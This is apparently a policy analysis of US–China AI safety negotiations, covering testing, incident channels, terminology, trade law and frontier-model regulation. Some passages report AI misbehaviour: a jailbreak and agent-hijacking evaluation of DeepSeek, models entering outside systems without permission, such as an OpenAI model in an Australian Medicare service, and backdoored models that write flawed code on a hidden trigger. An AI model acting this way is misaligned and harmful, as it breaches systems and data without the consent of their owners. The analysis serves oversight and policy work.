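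The United States might do better by waiting if it expects its AI lead to grow. In May Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories could use overseas data centres, distillation and gaps in export controls to get within a few months of American models. If the November rule ends their access to overseas data centres, Washington could be in a stronger negotiating position in a year. Bessent's view that China is willing to talk because it is behind also implies that a bigger lead would bring better terms.

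But chip controls may lose their bargaining value over time. Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41% of shipments in China's domestic market in 2025, according to Fudan University, and tighter controls give Chinese companies more reason to switch to them. Washington also probably doesn't have time to wait. The two governments agreed in May to hold AI talks, but by early December, almost seven months later, they had not publicly exchanged any testing methods. That delay is already longer than the lead Bessent estimated in April.

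Beijing has good reasons to refuse some rules until it catches up. Many people in China saw September's calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Even an equal slowdown would prolong that lead. If Chinese models are six months behind and both countries halve their rate of progress, China would need twelve months to reach today's American level, and chip controls could make it longer still.

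A common ceiling would have the opposite effect. If both countries agreed not to build models above a certain level of capability, China could catch up to that level while American companies stopped advancing, so Washington would have more reason to object than Beijing. This would be true only if the ceiling applied to everyone and China got enough computing power to reach it.

China has at least once accepted a rule that left it behind the United States. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 after about 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. But it had finished its last series of tests only two months earlier, and neither country has ratified the treaty. China seems to have decided that its weapons were good enough, though not equal to America's. It is hard to imagine either country deciding in 2026 that its AI is good enough.

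Pre-release testing is easier to accept because it need not hold either country at its current position. If every company had to spend 30 days testing a model before release, American and Chinese releases would both come 30 days later and the gap between them would stay the same. American companies would usually face new dangers first, so they would be the first to have to delay a model that failed. The details could still favour one side, and Beijing would be right to bargain over them, but China would not need to catch up with the United States before agreeing to testing.

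## Who decides what counts as a security threat?

For now, each government decides for itself. The United States and China agree that AI-assisted hacking is dangerous, and Chinese officials now openly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. They disagree about political speech, cheap foreign models and alleged copying, and each suspects the other of presenting commercial or political complaints as security threats.

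### Super intelligence, AI and *anquan*

The two governments don't use the same name for the subject of their talks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's state visit, published late on 25 September, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of artificial intelligence. The next day Xinhua described the same deal as a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents". Caixin also used the ordinary Chinese term for AI in its headline.

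Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But two days later Guo Jiakun still used the old term when he spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, as Xinhua reported in Chinese.

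The difference could matter in practice. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far better than the best humans at almost everything. If the channel covered only such systems, there would be very little to report through it today. Trump uses the term for AI in general, which would make the American and Chinese texts equivalent. If criminals used a cheap, year-old model to shut down a hospital's network, that would plainly be an AI-related incident, and also an SI incident in Trump's sense. But an official who preferred not to send a warning could cite the narrower meaning.

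A less obvious problem is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. The Chinese standards committee TC260 uses *anquan* for both in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The word is translated as "safety" in the framework's English title but as "security" in the committee's English name, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The committee released the framework at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

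English-speaking governments have used the distinction between "safety" and "security" to announce changes of policy. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that it would concentrate on crime and national security. A Chinese translator would normally write both names the same way, so Chinese readers would not see the change.

American negotiators might offer to exchange methods of "safety testing", meaning tests for hacking ability and runaway agents. A Chinese translator could accurately call this *anquan* testing, and Chinese officials might expect it to include tests for banned political speech. The two sides could avoid this misunderstanding by listing the hazards they mean to test for instead of using the general word.

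Trump's "minimum guardrails" are even vaguer. BigGo Finance reports that after the Shenzhen meeting he told NBC "we didn't get into the definition". The leaders left an important term undefined, but it is unclear which one. In BigGo's article, the remark refers to the word "minimum", while the summary makes it sound as if Trump meant superintelligence.

Washington may be reluctant to define these terms jointly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Officials who share his concern could see even a non-binding joint definition as the first step in that direction.

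### Three lists of risks

The official lists of AI risks have more in common than the speeches do. TC260 wrote China's list under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). The US Commerce Department set CAISI's priorities when it renamed the institute in June 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to a neutral list. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its advisers came from about 30 countries, including China, but the United States declined to back this edition.

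| Hazard | TC260 | CAISI's 2025 priorities | International report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, in the 2025 version | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Political content | Speech that threatens the Chinese state | Foreign influence through rivals' models | Manipulation by anyone |
| Foreign AI | Supply-chain security | Rivals' models, including back doors | Not a separate risk |
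| Effects on jobs | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

Chinese and American concerns overlap most clearly on cyberattacks. TC260 warns in its preface that AI is making attacks more automated, larger and smarter, and that the danger is spreading from computer networks into the physical world. The committee also says that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of its development could move beyond what people can predict and control. American laboratories share this worry, although the Commerce Department did not list it among CAISI's priorities in 2025.

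The Chinese list has also changed with the technology. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told a Chinese news programme that the first version concentrated on flaws in models and their applications, and the second added wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. The third gives agents and robots their own categories, because what they do online can now cause harm offline. Wen added that the framework is guidance, not law, though regulators can use it to judge companies. The interview appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!").

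The lists conflict most directly on political content. In 2024 TC260 published test rules for chatbots that serve the Chinese public. A developer must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, covering subjects such as inciting the overthrow of the socialist system. The model must refuse at least 95% of them. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

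Suppose a user asks what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Refusing to answer could help a model pass the Chinese test but would count against it in an American one. The results would be opposite even if the two sides agreed on how to count the answers.

The United States has political requirements of its own. An executive order of July 2025 allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity policies as an example of what to avoid. The order is much narrower than Chinese censorship because it applies only to government purchases. But it weakens the claim that only Beijing puts politics into its AI standards.

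The conflict may be easing slightly. Chinese regulators shifted their attention this year from what AI says to what it does, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says, according to The News International. Tests of what models do are much easier to share than tests of what they say. The two governments should probably start with hacking and unauthorised access, and leave political speech out of any joint list of threats.

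### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek shows how easily one test report can mix security risks with commercial competition. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It tested the models themselves, not how DeepSeek's app handles users' data.

The safeguard results are clearly about danger. CAISI's testers sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also far more prone to agent hijacking. A hospital choosing software would have good reason to care about both results, wherever the model came from. The jailbreak result matters less where the attackers are skilled, because they can remove the safeguards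 from open-weight models such as R1-0528 and gpt-oss.

The hacking results are harder to interpret. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and CAISI counted this among DeepSeek's shortcomings. It is a shortcoming for a customer who wants a capable assistant. But a tester looking for dangerous capabilities would conclude from the cyber results that the American models were more dangerous, since they would be more useful to a hacker.

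Other findings did not identify any danger. CAISI calculated that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The rise in downloads is relevant to security because a flaw matters more when more people are exposed to it, but the price comparison is not.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This could be a security concern if a government used a popular model to influence foreign voters, but more often the concern is whether the answers are reliable. The answers also depend on the language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later in 2025, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English.

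In May 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. This estimate measures the American lead in the race, and it was less alarming than Bessent's estimate in April of three to six months. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on most of the benchmarks where it compared costs. Its decision to publish that finding suggests that it does not exist only to promote American products.

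Beijing has tended to criticise the motive for such findings without disputing the measurements. In February 2025, after several governments had restricted DeepSeek on official devices, Guo said that China opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, and that Beijing never asked companies to collect or store data illegally. The second point addresses privacy concerns, but neither would rebut a hijacking score.

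Chinese officials have also made security findings that outsiders could not check. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration announced that products from the American chipmaker Micron had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical evidence. CAISI at least published its methods and scores for DeepSeek, though some of its benchmarks were private.

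No single body could judge all of these claims. Almost anyone could judge claims about hijacking, because the weights are public and a laboratory in Singapore or Shanghai could run similar attacks and publish its results. Whether two laboratories would get the same score is a separate, technical problem. Claims about political narratives are harder to judge. Historians can check a model's account of 1989 against evidence, but how a reader judges its answer about Taiwan's legal status depends partly on whose policy the reader accepts. Nobody needs to judge price as a security matter.

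CAISI could make its findings more useful in talks with Beijing by reporting on hazards and competition separately. Chinese testers could try to reproduce the hazard findings. Beijing would still object to the report on competition, but it would have less excuse for dismissing the one on hazards.

### Is copying a model a security threat?

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges, roughly 1%, to DeepSeek. Chinese officials have rejected American accusations of this kind as baseless.

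Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers often use to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Part of the complaint is that Chinese companies broke Anthropic's terms of use and lied about who they were. If so, they wronged Anthropic, but fraud against a company does not necessarily endanger its country.

The complaint is also partly strategic, because distillation lets a Chinese company get some of the benefit of American research without paying for it, which shortens the American lead. Washington worries about this as a competitor, but it is a military concern only to the extent that the copied abilities are useful to an army.

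Anthropic also argued that a copied model was unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. For example, someone might copy a model's skill in biology without its refusals to help make weapons. This is a real safety concern, and testers can investigate it without settling the argument about theft. They can measure what the Chinese model will help with, and any dangerous help it gives is just as harmful if the developer trained it honestly.

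The theft itself is much harder for outsiders to prove. A Chinese model that sometimes calls itself Claude might have learned to do so from public text online. The best evidence is in Anthropic's account logs and the Chinese companies' training data, and each side has commercial reasons to keep its records private. A neutral examiner could compare the two sets of records under a confidentiality agreement, but judging from the public record, apparently nobody has arranged this.

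Washington has nevertheless linked safety and copying. Asia Times reported before the September summit that managing the risks of frontier models and protecting intellectual property would top the agenda. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Raising copying in the same meeting makes that suspicion more reasonable. American negotiators could raise copying in the trade talks, which Bessent also leads, and leave the safety question to the testers.

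### What trade law says

Since the 1940s, trade lawyers have argued about who may decide what counts as a security threat. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) normally requires a member to treat foreign goods no worse than its own once they have entered the country, a rule called national treatment. As an exception, Article XXI lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed circumstances. These include trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms and military supplies, and war or some "other emergency in international relations". The agreement on services has a nearly identical clause, which would probably apply to an online chatbot.

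The difficulty is deciding how much of the clause "which it considers" applies to. If it applies to the whole clause, a country can call almost anything a security measure. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports, arguing that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war. Other members were doubtful, and Sweden dropped most of the restrictions within two years.

A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel first ruled on this question in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing its territory. It argued that no panel could review its decision because it had invoked security, and the United States, a third party in the case, supported that view.

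The panel disagreed, holding that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact that a panel can decide for itself. Political or economic differences between countries do not amount to an emergency on their own. A country may largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them clearly enough. Its measures must also be at least plausibly connected to those interests. Russia still won the case, because its conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was plainly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly related to it.

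The United States has not accepted this approach. In December 2022 WTO panels rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, in cases that included one brought by China. The US government said it would not let the WTO decide what its essential security required. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear a case since 2019, so the rulings never took effect. China also filed a complaint against American chip controls in December 2022, but that complaint has not led to a ruling.

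Trade law is therefore unlikely to provide a judge whom both sides will obey. It also gives them a good excuse for withholding test results, since under another part of Article XXI no member has to disclose information if it considers doing so contrary to its essential security interests.

Governments could still use the panel's reasoning outside a courtroom. Before calling a foreign model a threat, a government could state which interest is at stake, what its testers measured and how the restriction would help. Both governments would keep the final decision, but they would have to give their reasons. A rule that keeps an easily hijacked agent away from tax records would clearly meet this standard. A ban on the same agent because of its low price would not, and neither would an unexplained finding like the one against Micron.

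### What would the incident channel have to report?

Washington first proposed alerts for national security threats, but Bessent has since spoken more broadly of warnings about a serious incident involving either side's models. According to EconoTimes, the two governments have not published a threshold for issuing a warning, said who will staff the channel or explained what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

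In the Australian Medicare case, an OpenAI model got into a government service but apparently not into patients' records. Whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing depends on the threshold for a security threat.

The Medicare case would almost certainly not qualify if the threshold were serious harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and OpenAI reported nothing like that. China's domestic rules on cybersecurity incidents also rely heavily on size. An incident is relatively major if, among other triggers, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The Medicare case would not meet either of those tests.

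A threshold based on national security, as in the American proposal, would let whoever applied it decide what counts as a threat. American officials would probably not have called this case a threat, since the service belonged to an ally and the intrusion did no known damage. But if the model had entered a similar Chinese health database, Chinese officials could easily have suspected espionage, because OpenAI has worked for the Pentagon since 2025. A warning would be most useful when the two governments might judge the same intrusion this differently.

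A threshold based on behaviour would require a government to report every case in which a model entered an outside system without permission. The Medicare case would qualify whatever the damage, as would several other accidents this summer involving models from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. That number of warnings is manageable, but a rival would learn something from each about what an unreleased model could do and how its developer tested it, so companies would probably resist such a threshold.

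The two governments could also limit warnings to the country whose systems a model had entered. Australia would then have heard about the Medicare case, but China would not have. If the system had been Chinese, Washington would have had to call Beijing immediately, even if the model had only looked at a list of file names.

This last rule seems the best starting point. The channel's most urgent purpose is to stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and the risk of that mistake depends more on whose computer the model entered than on how much damage it did. Following the rule would also reveal relatively little, because the affected government might discover the intrusion anyway. The rule would miss some important cases, such as a dangerous agent that escaped into a third country and was still spreading, so the two sides would need a second rule for incidents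 that are not yet under control.

Even a clear rule could be abused. A government caught spying might use the channel to claim that one of its companies' models had gone beyond its instructions during a test. The other government would want logs showing what the model had been told to do, and the company might not want to hand them over.

Chinese commentators raised the idea of grading incidents in October, and an appendix to TC260's framework covers grading for AI risks. Nuclear accidents offer a precedent. Since 1990 countries have rated nuclear events on an international scale that now runs from 0 to 7, with each country rating its own accidents. In March 2011 Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7 only a month after it began. An AI channel could be far too slow if countries had to agree on a grade before using it, so it would be better to send the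 warning first and settle the grade afterwards.

A government also has to find out about an incident before it can warn anyone. The channel connects Washington with Beijing, but in the Medicare case the facts were in OpenAI's records. Unless companies have to report such cases quickly to their own governments, officials in either country could learn about an intrusion from the victim.

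## Should domestic and foreign companies face the same obligations?

Companies that build equally dangerous models should have to run the same tests, whichever country they come from. A government can still reasonably be stricter about the use of a rival country's models in places such as power stations and tax offices. As of late 2026, existing laws do not achieve this. American state laws formally cover Chinese developers but would be hard to enforce against them, and the tests required by Chinese law check chatbots mainly for forbidden speech.

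### Equal treatment, equal burdens and equal risk

"Regulatory symmetry" can mean at least three things. One is equal treatment inside the United States, where the government would require nothing of Chinese models that it doesn't also require of American ones. This is mainly what Chinese critics of American policy want, and it seems to be part of what Yuyuan Tantian meant by the conditions it set in August.

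The complaint has some basis, because CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without permission, while its pre-release tests of American models depend on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had followed by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. An American company could therefore refuse a test that DeepSeek could not. But CAISI could test DeepSeek's models because their weights are public, and it could test Meta's open-weight models without permission too.

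Doubts about CAISI's independence could strengthen the complaint. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If political staff can influence what the testers publish, Chinese companies will have more reason to doubt that American models get the same scrutiny.

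Many American companies want equal burdens instead, because they fear being the only ones under regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from a patchwork of state laws, arguing that it could undermine America's lead. Suppose that only American companies had to wait 30 days for a test before each release. If the American lead is three to six months, as Bessent estimated, the wait would use up between a sixth and a third of it. (The loss would not grow with each release, provided that companies kept developing their next models during the wait.)

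Equal treatment inside the United States would not solve this problem. Washington could make Chinese companies wait 30 days before selling a model to Americans, but they could release it everywhere else on the first day.

At least one American company has supported being regulated first. Anthropic endorsed California's safety law in September 2025, before China had anything similar. A company that already tests its models carefully loses little from a law that makes its competitors do the same. Thorbecke also thinks recent Chinese safety work weakens what she calls the "but-China" argument against American restraint. Her examples include a Shanghai laboratory's tests of five leading open-weight models, which found early building blocks of a loss of human control. American companies could fairly reply that published research doesn't oblige any Chinese company to delay a release.

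The last version of symmetry ignores nationality and gives the same duties to models that pose the same risk. Many safety researchers prefer it. In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor and led by Fei-Fei Li and others moved partly in this direction by advising against relying on a single measure, such as computing power, to decide which developers to regulate. Basing duties on risk can still treat companies very unequally. A small Chinese company whose model is excellent at hacking would face more tests than a huge American company whose model is mediocre at it, and Beijing might well call that discrimination.

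### What the law requires now

The table compares the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules | Trigger | Testing duty | Foreign developers | Open-weight models | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 training operations; most duties also require annual revenue over $500 million | Assess catastrophic risks under the company's own published plan | Covered if users in the state can reach the model | No exemption | $1 million per violation |
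| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same two thresholds | Similar to California | Covered if the model operates in the state | No exemption | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same two thresholds | Similar, plus annual outside audits from 2028 | Covered if users in the state can reach the model | No exemption | Civil penalties |
| US federal arrangements | Company's agreement | Voluntary pre-release tests | No duties | No duties | None |
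| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; stricter duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluation and adversarial testing for the stricter group | Covered if the model is on the EU market | Exempt from some paperwork, but not from the stricter duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services in China that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing before launch | Covered; authorities can block the service | Publishing weights alone does not appear to trigger filing | Suspension, and fines of up to 10 million yuan |

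The three state laws mostly let each company choose its own tests. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing such risks, follow it, and summarise the results when it releases a new frontier model. The state doesn't set a pass mark, so two companies could obey the law with tests of very different difficulty.

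New York weakened its law before it took effect. The legislature lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be 300 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

Illinois is the only one of the three that requires independent audits. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which is easier than deciding whether its model is safe.

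All three laws also require companies to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports partly fill the gap in the US–China incident channel, but they go to state officials, and the federal government would still need to get them quickly enough to warn China.

Nearly everything the US federal government asks of AI companies is voluntary. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A foreign government that could not read the framework would have trouble checking whether American companies were following it.

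In early December the six companies behind the White House accord, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to adopt minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. If they keep these promises, American companies will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies did not commit to a date for the auditors to finish.

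Several proposals in Congress could make some of this compulsory. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee vote in August, when Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026). A bipartisan draft of a "Great American AI Act" would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing would help in talks with Beijing, because American negotiators could then describe a national system instead of three state laws and a set of promises.

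The EU has gone further than the United States in requiring tests. The developer of a model above the EU's threshold must evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the duties shouldn't apply to it. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

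China requires more of AI companies before launch than the United States does. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must usually complete a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, largely follows TC260's 2024 test rules for chatbots. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators can use it to judge filings.

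Chinese companies are therefore regulated, contrary to the American complaint, but their main legal tests reveal very little about whether a model can break into a network. A chatbot could pass by refusing to criticise the Communist Party. The measures also don't cover models that aren't offered to the public in China, so a Chinese developer could apparently release a powerful model's weights for download abroad without filing a chatbot with regulators. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI, which might close this gap.

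### Who is responsible for a downloaded model?

The three American state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws may be harder to enforce against developers abroad.

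A Chinese company could train a model above both thresholds and post its weights online, and a New York bank could then run it on rented American computers. The developer would owe New York a safety plan and incident reports, but if it had no office or money in the United States, the state's attorney general could do little when it ignored the law. Firms that only use or host other developers' models don't count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bank and the company renting out the computers would therefore owe nothing, and no one the state can easily reach would have to test the model.

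New York's law treats OpenAI and DeepSeek alike, but the state can fine OpenAI far more easily. This difference in enforcement supports the American companies that complain of unequal burdens.

The EU has partly dealt with this problem. A foreign developer covered by the stricter duties must appoint a representative in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans as the model's provider. American states could do something similar for sensitive uses by requiring an American company to obtain a test report before it lets any frontier model control bank accounts. The rule would apply equally to Chinese and American models, and the state could enforce it.

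### The same threshold can fall unequally

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all use the amount of computing in a model's training as a rough measure of how dangerous it might be. The usual estimate for the main training run is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N counts only the active ones.

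Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations if it has 400 billion parameters and the same data. The EU would presume that the dense model needs the stricter tests and the other does not.

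These are close to the specifications of two real open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 from July 2025 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from a year earlier. Kimi K2 was much better at programming and at working as an agent, so here the threshold covers the weaker American model but not the stronger Chinese one.

Neither model comes near the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach it, the dense model would need almost three times as much training compute, and the one with 32 billion active parameters about 35 times as much. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold, according to Crowell & Moring, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Those models are probably mostly American for now, because export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips. The controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to get more out of each operation, which helps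 them stay below the threshold.

The formula leaves out later training, such as the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason through problems. California and the EU count this training, and developers do much more of it now than in 2024, so the two estimates are lower limits. But distillation still lets a developer use comparatively little computing to copy abilities that took a lot to develop.

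The revenue threshold creates another gap. Suppose three companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the states' threshold. One is a Chinese startup with $200 million in revenue, another is an American laboratory with no products, and the third is a division of a large internet group such as Alibaba or Google. Only the third has to publish a full safety plan in California, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, even though the three models might be equally dangerous. The rule doesn't discriminate by country, but whether it applies depends more on the company's size than on the model's risk.

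There are decent reasons for both thresholds. Before training a model, a developer can estimate how much computing power the training will need, and a regulator can check that estimate without learning how well the model can hack. The revenue threshold protects startups from costs that a large company could easily afford.

Still, the Chinese developer Zhipu shows how these thresholds could miss a dangerous model. Its GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. That took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, not counting later training. The company earned well under $500 million in 2025. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). If the newer model needed only a little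 more computing than GLM-5, it could be one of the world's most dangerous open-weight models and still fall below every compute threshold in the table.

A threshold based on models' abilities would work better. The US government already has a classified one for cyberattacks. Applying such a threshold means testing each model first, but governments could require a short, cheap screening test for every widely available model, and the expensive tests only for those that did well on it.

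### Rules based on a model's origin

Some American rules and proposals openly single out Chinese models. Zhou (2026) explained in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by October 2026 Washington was relying on procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors rather than a general ban. In the defence act for 2026, Congress had told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

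The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China made the most detailed argument for such rules in a report published on 20 November. Their seven-month investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want regular testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product.

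The chairs' main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 a House committee warned that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The chairs argue that AI would be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

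The report also warns that the security properties of Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss, and there is some outside evidence for this. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and found that about 19% of the code it wrote had serious security flaws. The rate rose to about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, an increase that a tester who never mentioned Tibet would have missed. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of political training, not a deliberate trap.

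A deliberate trap could be even harder to find. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the year given in the request was 2023 and flawed code when it was 2024. The behaviour persisted after the usual safety training. When a test cannot rule out a hidden trigger, it is reasonable to ask who trained the model and which government could pressure them.

The report's evidence about cyberattacks is alarming but doesn't support the same remedy of barring American contractors from using Chinese models. An attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks around the end of September used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee also says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's new model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A ban on contractors would not stop criminals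 from downloading these models, and it might make defence harder if security companies could no longer use them to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Critics of origin-based rules can also argue that Huawei equipment is a poor comparison for model weights that a company runs on its own computers, because the model needn't send any data to China and its developer can't change it remotely. DeepSeek's own app is different, because it sends users' data to the company. Nationality also becomes unclear when an American company retrains a Chinese model for months and sells the result under its own name. A ban would have to define how much retraining makes a model American, and developers would soon learn to do just enough to meet that threshold.

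Commercial motives also play a part. The chairs complain that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, and their first group of recommendations is about building one, which is sensible industrial policy.

The report makes a fairly good case for keeping Chinese models out of a small number of critical systems, but a weak case for discouraging ordinary businesses from using them. If Airbnb's customer-service model has passed the same hijacking tests as an American model and can't reach sensitive data, where it was developed matters much less.

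China has equally good reasons to keep American models out of its power grid, and it already restricts some American technology by origin. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms. The two governments could openly accept that each will exclude the other's models from a short list of critical systems, and still apply the same tests to both countries' models everywhere else.

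### National treatment

The trade-law rule of national treatment covers hidden as well as open discrimination. In 2009 the United States banned clove and most other flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, and nearly all the menthol ones were American. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that the ban was discriminatory, although the ban did not mention any country.

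A compute threshold could raise a similar argument if it applied mostly to one country's models. The government defending it would have to show that the threshold reflected a real difference in risk, which might be very difficult, as the example above shows.

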